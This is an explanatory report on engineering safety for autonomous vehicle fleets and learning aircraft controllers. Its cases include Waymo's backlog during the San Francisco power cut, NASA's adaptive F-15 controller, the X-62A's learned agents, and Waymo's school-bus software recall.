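Even if every car follows a safe rule, the group can come to a halt. Suppose four self-driving cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each direction, and each must let the car on its right go first. The car from the south waits for the one from the east, which waits for the one from the north, which waits for the one from the west, which waits for the one from the south, so none of them can move without breaking the rule.

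With three cars, one has nobody on its right, so it goes first and the others follow. A developer could test the rule with one, two and three cars and never see the problem.

Human drivers usually solve it when somebody waves or edges forward. A programmer could copy this by telling each car to wait three seconds and then edge forward, stopping if another car moves. But four cars with the same software would edge forward together, stop, and try again three seconds later. Random waiting times would break the tie. If a learned planner decides when to edge forward, it might break ties because of an accident of training, and retraining could remove that ability without anyone noticing.

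The platoon avoids circular waiting because the leader handles one request at a time. The group therefore depends on the leader and needs a way to keep operating when the leader responds slowly or not at all.

### Requirements on the group

Engineers can catch such problems earlier if they write requirements for the group as well as for its members. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this for swarms of robots. It is based on AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, and also has six stages. According to *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), the AERoS guidance emphasises specifying the swarm's emergent properties over the behaviour of each robot. An emergent property, such as a traffic jam, belongs to the group rather than to any one member.

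For a robotaxi fleet, the two kinds of requirement might look like this:

| Requirement on each car | Requirement on the fleet |
|---|---|
| Cross a dark traffic signal only when it is safe | Never block a junction for more than two minutes |
| Request help when uncertain | Answer within ten seconds, even if every car in a district needs help |
| Pull over if the trip cannot continue | Leave room for emergency vehicles, however many cars pull over |

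A fleet can fail every requirement on the right while each car meets those on the left.

Checking the requirements on the right needs a different kind of model. For a large swarm, researchers often count how many robots are in each state, such as moving, waiting or parked, instead of tracking each robot. Some then use a probabilistic model checker to calculate how those counts can change. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* notes that the numbers used in many such models don't come from simulations of the actual swarm, which makes the models' accuracy hard to judge.

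### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits at the junction for the answer.

Most of what is known about that evening comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and the city's transportation agency submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments.

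| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals fail. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to call some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
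| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and tries to park its cars or bring them in |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

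Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) appears to count stops as cars when it refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times.

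Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, while the city's records show at least four. The city thinks its count is too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

#### How a backlog forms

Waymo blamed the surge in confirmation requests, but its filing doesn't give how many there were. A simple model shows how such a surge can stop a fleet.

Suppose that remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute, and that each of 800 cars sends one every 40 minutes. The workers then receive 20 requests a minute, so the cars hardly wait. As the power cut spreads, each car meets more dark signals and sends requests more often. If each car sends one every eight minutes, the workers receive 100 a minute, so they are fully occupied but can just about keep up.

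With each car making one request every four minutes, the fleet would send 200 requests a minute if no car had to wait, but only 100 a minute can be answered. A queue builds up until each car waits four minutes for every four it drives, which brings the total down to 100 a minute. Half of the fleet is then standing still at any moment, usually at a junction.

The numbers are invented, but they may explain why the afternoon went smoothly and the trouble then came quickly. The workers can handle five times as many requests with almost no noticeable effect, but if requests then double, 400 cars stop. In March 2026, Waymo told city supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED.

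Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution during its early deployment. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the step was effective in smaller outages and that the company was adapting it to the size of its fleet. The fleet's growth was enough to make the precaution a hazard, without any change to the software. The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, with too many vehicles needing help at once.

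The city also had trouble reaching Waymo for help. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. According to a summary of the March hearing by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

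Suspending the service at 5:55 didn't clear the streets, because the cars that were already stuck couldn't move. The decision to suspend may not have been entirely Waymo's own, since the mayor had phoned one of its chief executives to ask for the cars' removal, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). A fleet, like a Simplex controller, has to switch to its fallback while the fallback still works. Parking 800 cars is easy at 3 p.m. but much harder once hundreds of them are waiting at blocked junctions.

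#### How much of the trouble Waymo caused

In Waymo's defence, the power cut would have disrupted San Francisco that evening even without robotaxis. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and when a car is unsure, stopping is safer than driving into a junction. The city accepts that it can't separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, and that most of the 3,978 emergency calls that day were unrelated to the robotaxis.

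The city still has good evidence of extra harm. It recorded 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The delayed ambulance matters more than the totals, because a stop that is safe for the car and its passengers can endanger a patient several streets away.

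A post by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the remote workers handle each car separately.

### Why failures coincide

Cars that run the same software have the same faults, such as the one that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. Whether they fail together depends on what triggers the fault, because a strange object in the road affects one car at a time while a power cut affects hundreds at once.

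Suppose each of 800 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on a given evening. If the failures are independent, ten or more cars will get stuck on about one evening in 70 million. If all the failures have a shared cause, the whole fleet will get stuck on one evening in 1,000, or about once every three years. The average is 0.8 stuck cars per evening in both cases. A tester who watched only one car would see the same failure rate in both, and could not tell which fleet was at risk of getting stuck all at once.

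Even a few shared failures change the result. If one in a hundred of each car's failures had a shared cause, the whole fleet would stop on one evening in 100,000, which is still about 700 times as likely as ten independent failures on the same evening.

The same mistake can make a backup look better than it is. If a car needs help on one trip in 1,000, and the remote workers are too busy to answer one request in 1,000, a car is left without help once in a million trips only if the two problems are independent. In San Francisco, the power cut caused both. It also cut the power to some of Waymo's facilities and raised the number of calls to the fire department by 58%.

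The shared cause can also lie inside the company's own system. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that local police blamed a "system failure". Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

Developers have ways to limit shared failures, but each covers only some causes. They can install an update on a few cars first, which limits how many cars a bad release affects but doesn't help in a power cut if the old and new versions both request confirmation. Running two independently written driving systems in one fleet would reduce the failures that all the cars have in common, but developers would have to assure both systems. The measure that takes the least work may be to list everything the cars share,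 such as maps, mobile networks, remote staff and depots, and work out what happens to the fleet if each one fails.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it had made two technical changes by the end of January 2026. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act earlier. Staff can also mark a district as having no power, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had hired. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo didn't commit to that.

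The alert is a run-time monitor for the whole fleet, and it addresses the slow reaction between 5:00 and 5:55. Marking a district is a bigger change because it removes some of the human checks Waymo had added for safety. Waymo therefore needs evidence that its cars can cross dark signals safely without those checks.

The 7,000 crossings provide a little evidence about the crash rate. If none of them led to a crash, the formula RAND used for road miles gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 2,300 crossings. That is a weak limit for a fleet that can make 7,000 crossings in a day. The crossings were also all in one city on one day, and remote workers had confirmed some of them.

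All the cars also share the marking system, so if staff mark the wrong district, or forget to remove the mark when the power returns, every car in the area gets the same wrong information.

Later events suggest that Waymo has still not solved the wider problem. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. In November, Waymo's cars added to traffic jams on flooded streets. The following week, the company suspended its whole San Francisco service as more storms approached (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

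None of these events tested the new handling of dark signals, so they don't show whether it works. The early suspension in November does suggest that Waymo had learned to use its fallback sooner, but with that fallback, a city that relied on robotaxis would lose them whenever the weather turned bad.

### A proposed recovery plan for fleets

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the UN rules on automated driving require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an archive of regulatory documents, lists this among the Commission's candidate amendments, along with a clearer division of responsibility between the companies that design vehicles and those that operate them. The working group that received the proposal is still planning the next phase of its work, in which UNECE expects at least two rounds of amendments.

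The archive's summary doesn't specify what a recovery plan would have to contain. A British paper for the same October meeting raises the closely related question of how a vehicle should perform when it doesn't get the remote support it expects. A rule on this would have applied directly to the cars waiting at San Francisco's junctions.

San Francisco has made more detailed requests to California's regulators. It wants each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, and to consult the local emergency services on the plan and rehearse it with them, on the road if necessary. Companies would have to update the plan whenever they added cars or expanded their service area. They would also have to tell the city, on request, where and for how long their cars had stopped, which Waymo treats as confidential information. From July 2026, a separate state law required companies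 to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds.

Requiring a new plan as the fleet grows would address the cause of the December backlog more directly than a rule about software updates, because a regulator who reviewed only code changes would have had no reason to recheck the confirmation step. A rehearsal could have exposed the problem if it had sent remote workers as many requests as the whole fleet could produce in a blackout.

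## Aircraft controllers that learned in flight or were retrained between flights

Software that never changes can still become unsafe when conditions change, as Waymo's confirmation step did when the fleet grew. With in-service learning, a controller adjusts itself as it operates. NASA tested this on a modified F-15 fighter in 2006 to find out whether neural networks could help a pilot fly a damaged aircraft. Since 2022, the US Air Force has used learned software to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, but engineers update that software between flights.

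### How the F-15 learned

An F-15 has a movable tail surface, called a stabilator, on each side. The two move together to pitch the nose up or down, and in opposite directions to help the aircraft roll. If the left one jams, pulling the stick back produces only half the usual pitching force and also makes the aircraft roll. NASA simulated a jam by having the flight computer hold the left stabilator still. In other tests, the computer made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing the response of the canards, two small surfaces ahead of the wings.

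Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the control loop, which ran 80 times a second:

1. From the position of the stick, the software calculates how fast an F-15 with good handling would pitch and roll.
2. A simplified model of the undamaged aircraft gives the control-surface movements that should produce this response.
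3. Conventional feedback compares the aircraft's actual motion with the target and adds a correction.
4. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, add a further correction.
5. If the error is large enough, a learning rule changes the networks' weights to reduce it.

The networks were tiny by today's standards. Each one multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results, and the three had only 23 weights between them. Each weight *W* changed according to this rule:

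$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -G\,(E\,B + L\,|E|\,W)$$

Here *E* is the error, *B* is the input that the weight multiplies, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The term containing *L* pulls the weight back towards zero, so it doesn't keep growing.

The controller did not learn from small errors. To set this "dead zone", engineers flew an undamaged F-15 fairly hard in a simulator and added 20% to the errors they saw. They also limited the size of every weight.

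The networks ran on a single research computer with no backup, so the main flight computers checked the networks' output. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, call this run-time monitor a "floating limiter". It set a narrow range of permitted commands inside a wide one. Commands could change instantly within the narrow range, but the range could move only slowly. If a command stayed at the edge of the narrow range for too long, or left the wide range, the monitor switched the research system off. The networks could therefore build up a large correction for a jammed surface but could not make a sudden large movement. The pilot also had three ways to switch the system off.

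The monitor did not check the load on the airframe. Engineers had wanted it to, but their load model needed too much memory, and flight data later showed that it wasn't accurate enough. Instead, the engineers allowed only manoeuvres with a predicted load below 70% of the design limit. The measured load on the ailerons still reached 84% a few times.

### Where adaptation helped and where it made handling worse

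Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold position. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for an aircraft the pilot can't control.

| Simulated damage | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less stable in pitch | A | 3 | 2 |
| | B | 4 | 2 |
| Left stabilator jammed in its normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
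| | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Jammed 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Jammed 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning helped when the aircraft was less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports later tests with more severe instability. In the worst case flown both with and without learning, the pitch control loop without learning could lose only 18% of its strength before the aircraft became unstable, compared with 44% with learning.

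With a jammed stabilator, pilot A liked the quicker pitch response, but pilot B got into a pilot-induced oscillation in two of the three cases. Such an oscillation occurs when the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response, so that each correction adds to the next error.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to one weight in the pitch network. It had grown large enough to reduce the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, but it also distorted the roll response. A larger weight in the roll network would have fixed this, but the dead zone, which engineers had added as a safety measure, kept that weight from changing much. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating.

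The pilots were also learning. Pilot A's rating with the jammed stabilator improved from 5 on the first flight to 3 on a later one, without help from the networks. Comparing the first rating with the result for the learning system would therefore attribute the pilot's own improvement to the networks.

NASA then redesigned the system. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found that one input to each of the pitch and roll networks rose and fell with the error that drove the learning, so its weight kept growing and made the controller react more and more strongly. The networks' corrections also arrived about 0.05 seconds late. This delay caused oscillations, and the resulting errors made the weight grow even faster. The new version dropped that input, shrank the dead zones, and learned more slowly during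 violent manoeuvres.

For the stabilator jammed in its normal position, the average rating was 4 without learning, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesign. The first two averages match the table's three ratings without learning and two ratings with the first version, so they are based on very little data. Pilot A also gave a 5 without having practised, which makes flying without learning look worse. Measured errors are better evidence. In one series of banked turns, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without learning and 7 with the redesigned system.

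The redesign succeeded because engineers studied this failure and adjusted the system for it. Bomben and colleagues had already concluded that the amount of tuning needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The tests show that in-flight learning can help with damage engineers have prepared for, but they are much weaker evidence that it can help with damage nobody expected.

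### What a stability proof shows

According to Burken and colleagues, a mathematical proof guarantees that the system's tracking error and weights stay bounded. The proof uses Lyapunov's method, which combines the error and the distance of the weights from their ideal values into a single quantity, a little like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If the learning rule can never increase this quantity, neither the error nor the weights can grow without limit.

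A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that damage makes an aircraft roll with a constant acceleration *d*. Conventional feedback reduces the roll-rate error *e*, and a single weight *w* learns to cancel the damage:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -2e + (d-w), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = Ge$$

The Lyapunov quantity is

$$V = e^2 + \frac{(d-w)^2}{G}, \qquad \text{which changes at the rate} \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -4e^2$$

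That rate is never positive, so *V* cannot rise above its starting value. If the error and the weight both start at zero, the error cannot exceed *d* divided by the square root of *G*. For damage of 20 degrees per second squared and a learning rate of 16, the limit is 5 degrees per second. Raising the learning rate to 100 lowers the limit to 2 degrees per second, so faster learning looks safer.

If the network's correction arrives 0.05 seconds late, as on the F-15, any learning rate above about 40 makes the error oscillate more and more widely. The algebra was correct but assumed no delay. With the delay, the higher learning rate leads to loss of control, even though the algebra gave it the better guarantee.

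Proofs of this kind usually need several assumptions:

- Some setting of the weights would cancel most of the effect of the damage.
- The control surfaces respond promptly and don't reach the end of their travel.
- Damage has not reversed the effect of a control, so that a command to roll left still rolls the aircraft left.
- Gusts and other disturbances stay within known limits.

Severe damage can break any of these, and engineers can't check them in advance for damage they haven't foreseen.

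Even if every assumption holds, bounded behaviour may not be safe. An aircraft that rocks from side to side by the same amount for an hour has a bounded error. The proof also treats the pilot's commands as given, but a pilot reacts to what the aircraft does, and the oscillations on the F-15 arose this way. Burken and colleagues cite the same proof for the original and redesigned systems, so the proof can't explain why pilots had trouble with the first and preferred the second.

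The weights can also keep changing within their limits. In Bosworth's tests they didn't settle, and one reached its limit when a pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre. The aircraft followed its target more closely but had less margin against fast oscillations, which could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The learning rule used only the tracking error, so it could not respond to the shrinking margin until oscillations began.

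### The X-62A: new software within hours

The agents that fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, are programs that learned air combat in simulation. They don't learn during a flight. They first flew the aircraft in December 2022 as part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023. By then an agent had flown mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

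*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, but it doesn't measure how much the agents' learned weights changed. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says its own team, working with the same aircraft, could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

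#### Steps before and during a flight

Public accounts describe the approval process only in outline. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, lists simulation, then tests on the aircraft's hardware, then supervised flight. The parked X-62A can act as its own simulator, so engineers can try a change on the ground. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that worked on the programme, says the team checked safety and training rules in the software before a 2024 flight. None of these accounts gives a score an updated agent had to reach before it could fly.

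*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) gives more detail about a separate plan to test a neural network that flies aircraft in formation. The planners required every scenario to be simulated before flight, and allowed flights only by day, in good visibility and between fixed altitudes.

Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) describes a typical flight. A safety pilot in the back seat takes the aircraft to the right height and speed. The person in front then uses a tablet to load an AI agent and presses a button to give it control. The safety pilot can switch back to the normal F-16 controls at any time. Only three people were qualified as safety pilots when the article appeared.

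#### The automatic limits

The aircraft also has automatic "safety trips", which date from the 1990s. According to The Air Current, they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told the publication that the school "left those alone" when it upgraded the aircraft for AI. He said every test had been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

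This is the Simplex design again. The trips trigger the switch to the fallback, which is the safety pilot flying on ordinary F-16 controls. This arrangement allowed engineers to replace the agent between two flights on the same day.

The flights provide little evidence about the agents themselves. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, but does not say how often the automatic trips did. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and needed no intervention, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one flight in seven needs one.

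The safety pilot may also have had little time to act. In head-on passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they could have closed the remaining distance in just over a second.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes newer software meant to take over more smoothly, by gradually blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. In September 2024 it completed all 14 test points on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying in these tests, so they don't show how well the software would restrain a learned agent.

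#### What doesn't carry over to a vehicle without a pilot

When a safety limit trips on the X-62A, a trained pilot takes over a working F-16. An uncrewed vehicle can use the same limits but needs another way to finish its journey. Thomas (2024) describes tests of learned agents on an uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft disconnected the agent if speed or altitude exceeded set limits, and software reduced any command that was too large. A remote pilot could also disable the agent at any time, but this requires a working radio link and someone watching, and a robotaxi company can't count on either during a power cut.

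The limits are harder to set for a car. An aircraft can measure its own speed, height and acceleration directly, and at 20,000 feet it usually has room to recover. A car may be within every limit on speed and braking and still be about to hit someone, so its monitor has to rely on perception to detect what is in the road, as Pek's safety layer does.

The safety pilots' record is also weak evidence about less careful supervision. A handful of specially trained pilots supervised the X-62A on short, closely planned flights, while the operator in Tempe was alone on a route that the fleet had driven thousands of times.

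### What aviation rules allow

The main guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is a concept paper, now in its second issue. It covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in service. It also covers only Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists a person or works alongside one, so it provides no route to approval for an aircraft with no human in charge.

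In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal rules on AI. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets out a general framework. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply that framework to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

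Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's proposed framework should later extend to reinforcement learning and generative models. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, as many air-combat agents are, may have to wait for that extension even if its developers freeze its weights. A controller like the F-15's, which changes its weights during flight, is even further from approval.

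The industry standard is also unfinished or very new. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked through a joint committee since 2019 on guidelines for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE calls the guidelines ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls them ED-324. The draft went out for consultation in August 2025, and the two bodies aimed to publish the final version in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

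They may not have met that date. EUROCAE still lists the committee's supporting information for the standard as a draft, due in June 2027. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due the same month.

### The case for and against freezing

When a model is frozen, everyone can examine the same weights. The proofs about ACAS Xu and the test results for SMIRK each apply to one set of weights. If 1,000 cars each learned separately, they would soon have 1,000 different sets, and a safe mile driven by one would be weaker evidence about the others. After a crash, investigators would also need to know what the weights were when it happened. Bosworth faced a version of this problem with only 23 weights. Standard stability analysis requires a controller that doesn't change, so Bosworth had to hold the weights at their average values to use it.

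The best argument against freezing a controller is that conditions can still change. Bosworth cites an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep angle without the fuel transfer needed to keep it balanced. The control system could not handle the resulting change in stability. Retraining the software after the flight would have been too late. An adaptive controller might have saved the aircraft, but nobody has shown that it would have.

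The evidence for a frozen model can also go out of date. Brakes wear, cities redesign junctions, and new kinds of vehicle appear, so a test result from two years ago may describe conditions that no longer exist.

The two sides are partly talking about different components. The F-15 could learn in flight because it compared its actual roll rate with its target 80 times a second, which showed at once whether the correction was working. A car could similarly compare how hard it brakes with how hard it should, and adjust its estimate of the grip on a wet road within fixed limits. But a pedestrian detector usually gets no such error signal. For example, it gets none if it misses someone on the pavement and the car drives safely past.

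That is a good reason to freeze perception and limit in-service learning to a few physical quantities that the vehicle can measure. Retraining can deal with slower changes, and it can be quick when a separate safety system protects the vehicle, as on the X-62A. But developers can retrain a frozen model for new conditions only after they notice it failing, and for a road vehicle the first sign may be a complaint from a witness.

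## Waymo and school buses: software updates after a recurring fault

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out, so the car should have stayed where it was, but it steered round the front of the bus, near the children, and drove away along the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, learned of this from a media report. NHTSA opened an investigation with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

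Waymo installed a fix across its fleet that November, but its cars went on passing stopped school buses.

### The incidents and the recall

Most of the early dates come from Waymo's own recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a release that changes how its cars predict what other road users intend to do |
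| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
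| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more stopped buses in Austin, Texas |
| 25 March | Another car does the same in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo owns the whole fleet and had updated every affected car three weeks before it filed the recall, so no cars went to a garage for it.

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring. It may be the Atlanta incident, which happened on the same day, but Waymo doesn't name the city and the accounts differ slightly. In one the car slows to 5 mph, and in the other it stops.

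Counts of the incidents vary by source and date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 and Atlanta's schools six. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that the Austin district told CBS News in early December that it knew of 20. By January, the district's count was about two dozen. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all issued for events between 25 September and 14 November. None of the incidents in the recall filing involved a collision. But in one Austin case, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

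In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district told Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo said its updates had fixed the problem. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had the November fix yet, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17, but that can't explain the incidents in January and March.

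### What caused them

Waymo says the fault involved an older feature that stops its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the prediction software, which it changed in the August release. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. With the fix, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of its way.

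This account is specific and fits the dates, but it is Waymo's own. The company doesn't say whether it retrained a neural network or rewrote code. Prediction software in robotaxis usually relies on learned components, so retraining is a reasonable guess.

The incident on 12 January happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

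1. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road.
2. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. The worker answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out.
4. The car drove past the bus.

The remote worker's wrong answer is established, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Investigators have to explain why the software needed the worker's input, what the worker could see, and why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. They have added the March incident to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

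If Waymo's account of the original fault is right, the November fix could have worked perfectly and still not prevented the January incident, because the car drove past the school bus due to a different cause from the one the fix removed.

In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. That is strong evidence that the hazard remained, but weaker evidence that the fix did nothing. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, so incidents had more time to occur afterwards, when school districts were also looking for them. NHTSA has not disclosed the total number of incidents, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, a 2026 post on the blog Bot Mutiny. Waymo replied, according to the same post, that it has had no citations since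 March, but schools were on holiday for much of that time.

### Where Waymo could have caught the fault

The recall filing also outlines how Waymo releases software. The company issues releases on a regular schedule and installs them in stages. It monitors the cars on the road, and an internal Field Safety Committee can order a fix outside the schedule. A separate Safety Board decides on recalls. For this one, the board considered evidence including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo says it validated the fix before installing it, but the filing doesn't describe the tests or the results required to pass them.

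Before the August release, engineers could have listed every feature that uses the car's predictions, including the one for priority vehicles. A simulation of a car waiting for a school bus could then have exposed the problem. The cars generally slowed or stopped correctly but then moved off too soon, so the simulation would have had to continue after the car stopped.

Installing the release in stages was another opportunity to observe how it handled school buses. The release took nearly four weeks to reach most of the fleet, but a small number of cars may meet very few school buses in that time.

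After the first known case on 22 September, Waymo took 38 days to decide on a fix and another 18 to finish installing it. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so it covered about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while they were analysing a rise in the rate of such events, so the monitoring worked, but slowly. The company could have kept its cars away from school-bus routes in the meantime. According to Koopman, it refused to take them off the road during school-bus hours.

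Engineers testing the fix needed to check every way a car might pass a bus, including because of a wrong answer from a remote worker. Replaying the September and October incidents would have tested only the fault they already understood.

### How a better average can hide a new failure

Software engineers call an update that breaks something that used to work a regression. Regressions are hard to avoid when retraining a network, because training adjusts the weights to reduce total error over all the examples, and the same weights handle many different situations. Training may well make a change that corrects 120 examples and spoils 70 others, since this reduces the number of errors, even if the network had handled those 70 correctly for years.

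Suppose engineers test an old and a new version on the same 10,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,730 | 70 |
| **Old version wrong** | 120 | 80 |

Suppose a software update raises accuracy on a 10,000-case test from 98% to 98.5%, and 40 of the cases involve a stopped school bus. The old version handled all 40 correctly, but the new one gets 12 wrong. Accuracy on school buses has fallen from 100% to 70%, but those 12 failures make up only 0.12% of the test. The overall score could still have risen even if the new version had failed all 40.

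Comparing the two versions case by case reveals the 70 regressions. Engineers can't reject every release with a regression, because they could then hardly ever retrain. They can sort the cases by situation and reject any release with a regression where a mistake could kill someone. But 40 cases are too few for this check, because a version that passed all 40 could still fail with up to about one school bus in 14, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails with fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a failure, most of which would have to come from simulation.

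Testing the retrained network alone may not be enough either. Waymo's new predictions could have been more accurate and still have caused the fault. For instance, the network might correctly predict that the driver of a stopped bus will soon want to pull out. The feature for priority vehicles could then treat the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and move it. The prediction test would show an improvement, and only a test of the complete driving software would show the car leaving too early.

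### Keeping a safety case up to date

Engineers can keep a safety case current after release by linking its claims to measurements from the road. A safety performance indicator is one such measurement. If it crosses a set threshold, the claim linked to it may no longer hold.

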